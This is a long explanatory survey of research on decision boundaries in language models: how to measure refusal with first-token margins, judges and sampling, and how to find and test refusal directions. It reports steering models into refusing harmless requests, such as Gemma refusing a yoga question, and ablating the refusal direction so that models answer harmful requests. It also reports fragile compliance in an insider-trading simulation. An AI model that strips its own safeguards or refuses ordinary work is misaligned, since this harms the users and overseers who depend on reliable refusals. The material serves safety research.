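# Locating decision boundaries inside language models: finding the small changes of internal state that flip behaviour

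## What it means for a model to sit near a boundary between behaviours

A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which a classifier gives two answers equal probability. A program that sorts handwritten digits has such a boundary between its 4s and its 9s, and changing a few pixels can move an image near the boundary from one class to the other. Large language models seem to have similar boundaries between behaviours, such as refusing or complying with a borderline request, or reporting honestly or deceptively on their own work. A model sits near one of these boundaries when a small change to its internal state, the numbers it holds partway through its computation, would switch its behaviour even though the request stays the same. Knowing where these boundaries lie would help people judge whether a model is safe to use, because a refusal that a slight disturbance can undo is less reliable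 than one that survives a large disturbance.

### From text to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give the standard description of a transformer layer. It holds two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each module adds its output to what was there before:

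h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the running vector h at each token position, and an activation is its value for one token at one layer. The modules only add to h, so if an experimenter inserts a vector at layer 10, it stays in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, so that token i gets

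p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next one.

If only two tokens matter, say one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, with logits z₁ and z₂, the softmax total cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is exp(z₁ − z₂). The difference between the logits is therefore the log-odds, the natural logarithm of that ratio. With only two possible outcomes, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−m)), converts log-odds of m into a probability. Log-odds of 0 give 50%, 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98% and 6 gives 99.8%. Adding 2 to the log-odds therefore raises the probability by 38 percentage points when they start at 0, but by less than 2 points when they start at 4. Log-odds are one example of a margin, a number whose sign gives the side of the boundary and whose size gives the strength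 of the preference.

### What an experimenter can disturb

One way to disturb a model is to change its prompt. In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, Aithos placed seven models in a simulated trading job where an illegal inside tip could save the company, and ran 300 trials for each wording of the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 43% of trials when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. The GPT and Claude models tested always refused, so this fragility varies a good deal between models.

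Another way is to change the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reported that safety-trained models stayed safe within a region around their original weights and lost their safety outside it, with a change "as steep as a step function". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that a single large training update can move a model out of the safe region, whereas many small updates might have kept it inside.

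The remaining option is to edit the internal state, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. The main tool is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often build the vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set. Steering shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour, but it does not by itself explain the mechanism. A vector that works on one task or model may also fail on another.

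Boundary research mainly examines activations, the model's internal state, because an experimenter can change them gradually for a single input. Words are discrete, so an experimenter can't change a company's name by 1% and then by 2% to compare the effects. Changing the weights alters the model's response to every input at once. An activation can be moved by any amount in any direction, which makes it possible to speak of distances. However, an edited activation may be one that no real prompt would produce, and an overseer learns little about ordinary use from a boundary that only an experimenter can reach.

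### Regimes, boundaries and the size of a push

A behavioural regime is a class of outcomes, such as refusing or complying, that a model produces reliably over a range of internal states. The boundary between two regimes is the set of internal states at which both are equally likely. Since an activation has thousands of coordinates, this boundary is usually a surface. The distance to it depends on the direction of travel, which is a unit vector in activation space.

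Whether a push is small depends on the length, or norm, of the activation it moves. This norm varies between models and layers, so one convention gives the size of the push as a share of it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied malicious requests in Indic languages that a multilingual model had complied with. Adding a vector that represents harmfulness, at about 27% of the usual norm, restored refusal in 65% of these cases. The same push made the model refuse only 4% of benign requests. A random vector of equal length changed the outcome in about 13% of the malicious cases. The random vector is the more informative comparison because it separates the effect of the direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

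The other convention is an angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation a towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · u

Here ‖a‖ is the norm of a, and u is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to a, scaled to length one. Adding a vector at right angles to a, with 27% of its norm, turns the activation by about 15 degrees and lengthens it by less than 4%. Neither convention sets a threshold below which a push counts as small. A reasonable working test is to count a push as small if a random push of the same size usually leaves the behaviour unchanged.

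### A toy network with two basins

Why would a small push have a large effect? In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) treats a model's layers as the time steps of a moving system. Each layer takes the current state x and returns x + f(x), which has the form of an Euler step. This is the simplest way to compute motion numerically. One calculates the velocity at the current position and moves a short way along it.

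Take a network whose state is a single number x, and let every layer apply

x → x + 0.5(x − x³)

A fixed point is a state that the layer leaves unchanged. Here that requires x − x³ = 0, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1. The slope of the map is 1.5 − 1.5x². At zero the slope is 1.5, so each layer multiplies small differences near zero by 1.5. At −1 and +1 the slope is 0, so small differences near those points disappear almost at once. Twelve layers give the following values.

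| Start | After 3 layers | After 6 | After 9 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.034 | +0.114 | +0.370 | +0.893 |
| −0.01 | −0.034 | −0.114 | −0.370 | −0.893 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.92 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The starts at +0.01 and −0.01 are 0.02 apart, and the network widens that gap to 1.79, about 89 times its original size. The starts at 0.90 and 0.92 are also 0.02 apart, but the network erases the difference within three layers.

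The basin of a fixed point is the set of starts that lead to it. Starts between 0 and about 1.73 belong to the basin of +1, and starts between about −1.73 and 0 belong to the basin of −1, so the boundary between these two regions is at zero. A state near zero behaves much like a ball on a hump between two valleys. A start at 1.8 jumps to −0.22 in one layer and then moves towards −1, so a push towards +1 that is too strong can overshoot its basin and lead to −1 instead.

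Suppose the state also contains a number y, which each layer halves. A push of 0.5 along y shrinks to about 0.0001 after twelve layers, but a push of 0.02 along x, given to a state at x = −0.01, changes the final result. The direction x is unstable near the boundary, meaning that the layers amplify differences along it. A real model may have only a few unstable directions among thousands of others. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, which is one reason random pushes tend to do so little.

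Farid points out that a language model has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so the mathematics of infinitely many identical steps does not carry over directly from the toy. Even in the toy, a start at 0.0001 has only reached 0.013 after twelve layers and has not settled when the network ends. For a language model, "basin" must therefore mean, more loosely, a region of states that later computation draws towards the same result. Whether real models have such regions has to be measured. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do.

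### Where the question came from, and the claim under test

The question draws on three lines of research. The oldest is the study of adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier puts them in the wrong class. The second treats deep networks as dynamical systems, an approach Farid traces to work on residual networks in 2017. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also takes this approach, following the residual stream as a path through activation space. Storm, Linander and colleagues connected these two lines in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023). They followed an adversarial attack that turned a handwritten 9 into a 4, and measured the network's sensitivity by its finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow from layer to layer. Sensitivity was low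 at first, rose near the decision boundary and fell again beyond it. On a simpler task, however, the regions of high sensitivity faded as the networks became wider, so they may also be faint in language models, which are very wide. The third line is steering, which gained attention when researchers found that a single direction could switch refusal on or off in open chat models.

Together these strands give reason to hope that a few unstable directions decide important outcomes, and that an overseer can find and watch them. If so, a monitor could track a handful of numbers instead of thousands and raise an alarm when a model drifts towards a boundary, perhaps before any harmful text appears.

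Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, represent desirable output by a vector B and undesirable output by a vector D, and project the model's late internal state r onto the difference between them, x = r · (D − B). They argue that output tips from desirable to undesirable when x rises through zero. With no fitted parameters, this rule correctly sorted 19 of 21 test cases into immediate and delayed tipping, and Huo and Johnson conclude that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk". The result is encouraging, but it comes from GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with at most 12 billion parameters, which are old and small by 2026 standards. There is also support from a chat model. Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to explain why the sky is blue by steering a single token position.

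Other evidence points the opposite way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a direction that separates refusing from complying when the harmfulness of the request stays the same. It found that the decision was spread over many dimensions and that no single direction could cleanly steer it, though a classifier that used the whole activation could still predict the outcome fairly well. This matters for the hopeful claim because being able to predict a decision doesn't mean being able to control it. Prediction alone might be enough for an overseer, but only if the classifier works on requests it wasn't trained on and predicts the outcome early enough for the overseer to act.

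## Choosing the outcome and measuring which side the model is on

The position of a boundary depends on how the experimenter defines and measures the outcomes it separates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A rule that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the response as compliance, while a human reader may judge the joke harmless. Both criteria are reasonable, but they put the model on opposite sides of the boundary.

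Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of responses that an evaluator counted as harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Of all 1,040 responses, the evaluators unanimously judged 918 harmless and 10 harmful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful. The measured rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful and 1.3% when only 5s did. Changing the cutoff can therefore move a measured boundary even when the model stays the same. Studies of honesty face the same problem, since they must first define what counts as a lie.

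Once the experimenter has settled on a definition, there are three common ways to measure which side the model is on.

| Measurement | Cost for one prompt | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| First-token margin | One pass over the prompt, with no text generated | The opening word may not match the rest of the response |
| Judge model | One full response and one reading by the judge | The judge's mistakes, and the chance that another response would have come out differently |
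| Share of repeated samples | Often 10 to 100 full responses, each with a reading by the judge | The judge's mistakes and sampling error |

### The first-token margin

Chat models that answer immediately tend to open their refusals with a few stock phrases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". An experimenter can therefore estimate the outcome from the probabilities of the first token alone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced such a score, the log-odds of refusal tokens against all other tokens, and *Steering to Say No* (2026) still uses it for models that take images. One drawback is that the score counts every token missing from the refusal list as evidence of compliance, including tokens that could open either kind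 of response.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, instead compare two lists. Let R be the set of tokens that open refusals, C the set that open compliant answers, and zₜ the logit of token t at the first position of the response to input x. The margin is

G(x) = log Σ_{t∈R} exp(zₜ) − log Σ_{t∈C} exp(zₜ)

Each half of the formula is a log-sum-exp, which combines the logits of a list of tokens into one number. G is therefore the log-odds of a refusal opener against a compliance opener. Suppose the refusal openers "I" and "Sorry" have logits of 12 and 10, and the compliance openers "Sure" and "Here" have logits of 9 each. Ignoring the other tokens, the two halves are 12.13 and 9.69, so G is 2.43 and a refusal opener is about 11 times as likely as a compliance opener.

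The refusal list contains "I", "I'm", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "As", "Cannot", "No" and "Apolog" (the start of "Apologies"). The compliance list contains "Sure", "Here", "Certainly", "Okay", "To", "Yes" and "Of". Many helpful answers could also start with "I", so Foo and Lee checked the stored responses of their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni. All 300 refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Other models might need different lists.

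They also compared the sign of G with labels from judges that read the full text. The two agreed on 81% of 180 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement reached 97% where G was above 3 or below −3, but was only 70% among responses produced after an edit to the activations had brought the margin close to zero. This is a problem for boundary research because the margin is least reliable at the boundary. The check also covers only one model.

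A large change in the margin doesn't necessarily change the written answer either. Foo and Lee made edits that lowered G by similar amounts in four models, but the results were very different.

| Model | G before the edit | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
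| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Subtracting the changes from the starting margins suggests that the average margin ended below zero in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral and stayed above zero in the other two models, which fits the written outcomes fairly well. But fewer answers changed in Voxtral than in Qwen2.5-Omni, even though Voxtral's average margin ended lower. These estimates are rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

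Other work shows that the choice of openers matters a lot. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as its score. It accounted for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled responses, but its AUROC on a balanced sample was only 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Howard and colleagues matched the opening words against a longer list of refusal phrases and still missed 20% of Qwen2.5's refusals across three datasets, compared with 2.5% of Llama-3.1's. Most of the missed refusals began with a deflection or with wording that was not on the list.

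The margin's main advantage is that it takes little compute to measure. It also varies smoothly with the activations, so an experimenter can calculate how a small change to them would affect it. This makes it useful for searching through many prompts or directions, provided that someone then checks the results on full responses.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, so a first token such as "Okay" or "I" doesn't show whether the model will refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the outcome is already fixed when the reasoning begins. Using 1,946 prompts and four open models, they sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers from each chain. A judge scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, without seeing the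 reasoning.

The scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among all the answers to a prompt, so the prompt alone did not settle the outcome. In the extreme case, one chain leads to five 0s and another to five 1s, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 over the whole prompt and zero within each chain. A margin measured at the first token cannot reflect a choice that the model has not yet made.

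Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the first word of the reasoning predicted the final outcome little better than chance, while a probe on the activation at the same position reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. This is consistent with Yamaguchi and colleagues, because many prompts in a broad test set have a nearly certain outcome, which a probe can detect early, and the choice of chain matters most for the remaining prompts. An experimenter could compute G at the first token of the final answer instead, but the result would describe only one chain of thought. For reasoning models, it is safer to sample many chains and label the final answer of each. Resampling from points inside the response can then show where the outcome became likely.

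### What a judge model gets wrong

A judge model reads the request and the whole response, and returns a label or a graded score. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which combines a yes-or-no judgement of refusal with ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is. Graded scores show gradual changes that a label would hide. However, a mean score of 0.5 may come from ten half-helpful answers or from five refusals and five full answers, and only the second case suggests that the model is close to a boundary between refusing and answering.

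Disagreement between human raters limits how accurate a judge can be. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two human raters agreed with each other on 89% of compliance labels and 90% of refusal labels. The judge matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors counted a safe response as compliant. *SARSteer* (2025) found that its judge also erred mostly in this direction on 500 responses from audio models, calling 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe but only 3 of 186 unsafe responses safe.

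This kind of bias in the judge shifts the measured boundary. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a model that gives unsafe answers half the time would appear to do so 56% of the time. The measured rate would reach 50% when the true rate is about 43%, so the boundary would seem closer to the refusing side than it is. Hand-labelling a few hundred responses is enough to estimate the error rates and correct for them.

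Refusals seem easier to label than compliance. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main refusal judge on 94–95% of responses to benign requests, but with the main compliance judge on only 85–91% of responses to harmful ones. Unusual text is even harder to label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts and found accuracy close to chance in many settings. This result overstates the error on typical responses, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But strong steering can garble a model's text, so a judge that does well on ordinary responses needs to be checked separately on steered ones.

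### Partial compliance as a third outcome

Many responses neither refuse nor fully comply. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each at various settings, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. Merging partial with full compliance lowered the figure to 17.8%, and merging partial compliance with refusal lowered it to 11.4%, so more than half of the apparent instability came from movement between refusal and partial compliance. Some of it also came from the judge, which gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical texts from one model.

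In 20 responses to one request for copyrighted material, the model refused twice, answered partially 11 times and answered fully 7 times. Its compliance rate is 90% if partial answers count as compliance and 35% if they count as refusals, so which side of the boundary the model is on depends on how partial answers are scored.

Three ordered outcomes have two boundaries between them, and each can have its own margin. For this prompt, the log-odds of refusing against giving any help are ln(2/18) = −2.2, and the log-odds of withholding full help against giving it are ln(13/7) = +0.6. The model is well past the boundary where it starts to help and slightly short of the one where it helps fully. A push might change one margin but not the other, which a two-way label would obscure.

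*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) also used three categories, coding 3,274 responses from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by hand. Each model received about 65 base prompts, each in 25 wordings. Both models refused over 94% of the time, yet 28% of base prompts for GPT-4o and 32% for GPT-4.1 produced at least one response that was not a refusal. About a third of GPT-4.1's non-refusals were partial. Heverin's regression clustered tests by base prompt, so that a few fragile prompts would not be mistaken for a general pattern. He also measured how mixed the outcomes were using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each outcome. Entropy is 0 if every response falls in one category, 1 bit for an even split between two, and 1.58 bits for an even split among all three. It ignores which outcomes are mixed, so 24 refusals and one partial answer score the same as 24 refusals and one full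 answer.

Heverin treats partial compliance as a failure, but developers now train for some forms of it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, safe high-level guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Anthropic's guidance for Claude also allows the model to help with part of a task, as long as it is open about what it leaves out. For these models, "partial" covers both a careful answer and a leak of dangerous detail. Yuan and colleagues grade safety and helpfulness separately, and a boundary study of a recent model should probably do the same.

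### How many samples are enough

The most direct measurement is the share of repeated samples in each regime, which shows how close the outcomes are to an even split. A single response is a poor substitute. Larsen found that one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, but the mismatches are probably concentrated among the borderline prompts that researchers need to study boundaries.

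If the true share is p and the experimenter draws n independent samples, the standard error of the measured share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an even split, 25 samples give a standard error of 0.10 and 100 samples give 0.05. So with 25 samples, a prompt exactly on the boundary will usually show a share between 30% and 70%, which is a margin between −0.85 and +0.85. Even if all 25 responses are refusals, the true rate of other outcomes could be as high as 11%.

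The difference between two conditions is more uncertain than either rate alone, because both rates have sampling error. The standard error of the difference is about 0.14 with 25 samples per condition and 0.07 with 100. If a push raises compliance from 50% to 60%, an experimenter needs nearly 400 samples per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. An experimenter who tests 20 useless directions at that level should expect one of them to look effective.

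These errors carry over to the boundary's position. If refusals fall from 60% to 40% as a push grows from 20% to 30% of the activation's norm, the boundary is at 25%, but an error of 10 percentage points in the measured refusal rate moves the apparent crossing by 5% of the norm. Two runs on an unchanged model could easily put the boundary at 22% and 28%, and someone might mistake the difference for a real shift.

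Extra samples from the same prompt add less information than independent ones because they tend to be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed that standard errors that account for groups of related questions can be more than three times the naive ones, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the same point to repeated samples of one item. With m samples per prompt and a correlation of ρ between samples from the same prompt, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all samples were independent. For 40 prompts with 25 samples each and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 13, so the 1,000 responses are worth about 77 independent ones, and the standard error at an even split is 0.057 instead of 0.016. When the same prompts appear with and without a push, it is better to compute the change for each prompt and then take the standard error of those changes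 across prompts.

### Choosing prompts and keeping some for testing

Most prompts are of little use for finding a boundary because the model responds to each one the same way nearly every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests. For their closer analysis, they kept only prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 but varied little once the chain of thought was fixed. If every score is 0 or 1, that threshold means a compliance rate between about 25% and 75%. For a model without a chain of thought, the experimenter can screen a large pool by first-token margin, which takes little compute, and repeatedly sample only the prompts with margins near zero.

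Some prompts selected this way will look evenly split only by luck, so the experimenter should draw new samples before estimating their true rates. Mixed outcomes also cluster by subject. In Larsen's data, 89% of copyright requests were unstable and none of the self-harm requests were, though there were only 15 self-harm requests. A set chosen only for mixed outcomes could be mostly about copyright, and a direction found with it might have little to do with refusal in general. Setting a quota for each subject reduces this risk.

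Experimenters should test a direction on prompts that were not used to find it. A random split is often too lenient, since requests about the same subject share much of their wording. Foo and Lee held out four whole categories of harm, including cybersecurity and fraud, and fitted their directions on the other ten. They also fixed their lists of opening words before making any edits. Experimenters should fix judge cutoffs and the rule for partial answers in advance too, and if they need to choose a layer or tune the size of a push, they should use a third set of prompts.

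## Finding candidate directions from labelled examples

Pushing a model's activations in a random direction usually has little effect, so experimenters need a way to choose directions worth testing. The most common way is to compare activations from two labelled sets of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Unsupervised methods need no labels, but most research on refusal has started from labelled examples.

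### The difference of means

Arditi and colleagues used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They collected 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran each model on all of them, and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They took the recordings at the few token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the response, where the model has read the whole request but has written nothing yet. For one layer and position, let h(x) be the activation for prompt x, A the set of harmful prompts and B the set of harmless ones. The difference of means is

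r = (1/|A|) Σ_{x∈A} h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} h(x)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of prompts. Dividing r by its norm gives a unit vector, u = r/‖r‖, which is the candidate direction. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single prompts and keeps whatever differs consistently between the two sets. That can include things the experimenter doesn't care about. If the harmful prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, r will partly represent length.

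Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five usable positions gives 160. Arditi and colleagues used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose among the candidates, then tested the chosen direction on prompts they had not used in either step.

The number of prompts needed depends on the behaviour. One way to check whether there are enough is to compute the direction several times from different prompts and compare the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that 32 prompts of each kind were enough for refusal, since directions from separate samples of the same category had an average cosine above 0.95. Other behaviours need more prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues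 (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and opinions.

### How a probe's direction differs

A logistic probe also starts from labelled activations, but it learns to predict the label. It estimates the probability of refusal for an activation h as the sigmoid of w · h + b, and training fits the vector w and the number b to the labels. The probe's own boundary is the flat surface where w · h + b = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to this surface and can also serve as a candidate direction.

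Unlike the difference of means, the probe takes account of how activations vary within each group. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first averages 1 for refused prompts and 0 for answered ones, and the second averages 0 for both. Within each group, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate. The best linear classifier uses (1, −0.9), because subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. If the activations in each group are normally distributed, the classifier has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the difference of means.

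If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a push along the probe's normal has 74% of the effect of an equally long push along the difference of means, even though the probe is the better predictor. It also changes the second coordinate for no benefit.

If two groups are bell-shaped and have the same scatter, the best linear classifier uses the direction w ∝ Σ⁻¹r, where r is the difference between the group means and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. A logistic probe also finds this direction when given plenty of data. The direction is the same as that of r when the scatter is equal in all directions.

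Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave like the example. On three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, they tried a series of directions w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best classifier, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. To keep a direction from scoring better merely because it disturbed the model more, they compared pushes that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was either at the difference-of-means end or nearer to it than the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

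The pure difference of means was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering. They calculated their directions from the formula, but a trained logistic probe can give a different direction when there are fewer prompts than coordinates.

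Another problem is that a probe fitted to too few prompts can separate the two groups without having learned a real difference between them. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted probes to 1,000 activations for each behaviour, and they separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that steering barely affected. That separation is weak evidence of a real difference, because the activations had 4,096 coordinates, and a flat surface can nearly always separate 1,000 points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels. Testing the probe on held-out prompts is the only way to tell whether it has learned a real difference.

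### Testing whether a direction causes the behaviour

A probe that works on new prompts may have found only a correlate of the behaviour. If most of the requests a model refuses happen to be short, a direction that represents length will predict refusal, but moving activations along it may not change whether the model refuses. Later layers might also not use a direction, even if it carries the right information.

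One way to test a candidate direction u is to add αu to the activations, raise α in steps and measure how the outcome changes. If refusals become steadily more common, the direction can produce refusal, though the model may not normally use it to decide whether to refuse.

Another test is to remove the direction u by subtracting each activation's component along it. If the behaviour weakens, the model was relying on that component, or at least on something the edit disrupted. The direction may still matter if the behaviour persists, because the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

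Both tests need to compare the candidate with several random vectors of equal length. A direction no better than random would have a 1% chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random vectors. Sadeghi and Becker match random vectors to the candidate by their side effects on neutral text rather than by length, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the difference of means gives another comparison, a useless direction built from real activations.

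Steering also has less effect when the outcome is more settled beforehand. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards saying that they did not know the answers to factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answer came up in at most two of five repeated samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where the same wrong answer came up in at least four. A direction that works near the boundary could therefore seem ineffective if it is tested only on prompts far from it.

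### The dispute over the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues applied both tests to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the difference of means made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests much less often. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal, but showing that one direction works does not rule out others.

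Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions. They started from random vectors, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted them until adding them produced refusals and removing them had little effect on harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors, with no negative weights, and almost any vector inside these cones affects refusal. The effect became less consistent as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

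Wollschläger and colleagues showed that the basis vectors of a cone can affect each other even though they are at right angles. When they removed one direction, another at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others anywhere in the network, and found several that still affected refusal more than random vectors did.

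It is also unclear whether the original direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the last token of the whole prompt.

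Joad and colleagues computed two directions in Gemma-2-9B, one by comparing refused harmful requests with answered benign ones, and the other by comparing refused benign requests with answered benign ones. The average cosine between them was only about 0.10. This suggests that much of the usual "refusal direction" represents the difference between harmful and benign requests, although the direction based only on benign requests was less stable.

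The evidence that refusal is non-linear is weaker. In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) mapped activations from six models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, using a linear method, PCA, and two non-linear ones, t-SNE and UMAP. They scored how well each map separated harmful from harmless prompts, from 0 for complete overlap to −1 for very strong separation. For Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP. However, t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together, so they tend to produce tighter clusters anyway. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not edit any activations to test whether the curved structure affects refusal.

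### Many directions and nearly one control

Joad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They divided refusals into eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions differed between categories. The cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.95 or more between directions computed from different samples of one category.

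They then steered the model along each direction and counted refusals of harmful and benign requests. The table shows five of the eleven directions. The size of the push is the length of the added vector.

| Source of the direction | Push of 30: harmful refused | Push of 30: benign refused | Push of 60: harmful refused | Push of 60: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 100% | 66% |
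| Incomplete requests | 92% | 38% | 94% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 98% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

At a push of 30, the share of benign requests refused ranges from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so pushes of equal length don't have equal effects. But a push of 60 along the "person" direction gives almost the same refusal rates for benign and harmful requests as a push of 30 along the "crimes" direction. The directions seem to have the same effect at different strengths, though this comparison can't detect small differences because refusals of harmful requests were already close to 100%. The absolute rates also call for some caution, because the test set should have given a 50% refusal rate for benign requests without steering, yet a push of 10 towards refusal gave only 20–29%.

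A little geometry shows how many directions can act as one control. Suppose the direction for category k combines a shared direction s with a part tₖ of its own:

uₖ = c · s + √(1 − c²) · tₖ

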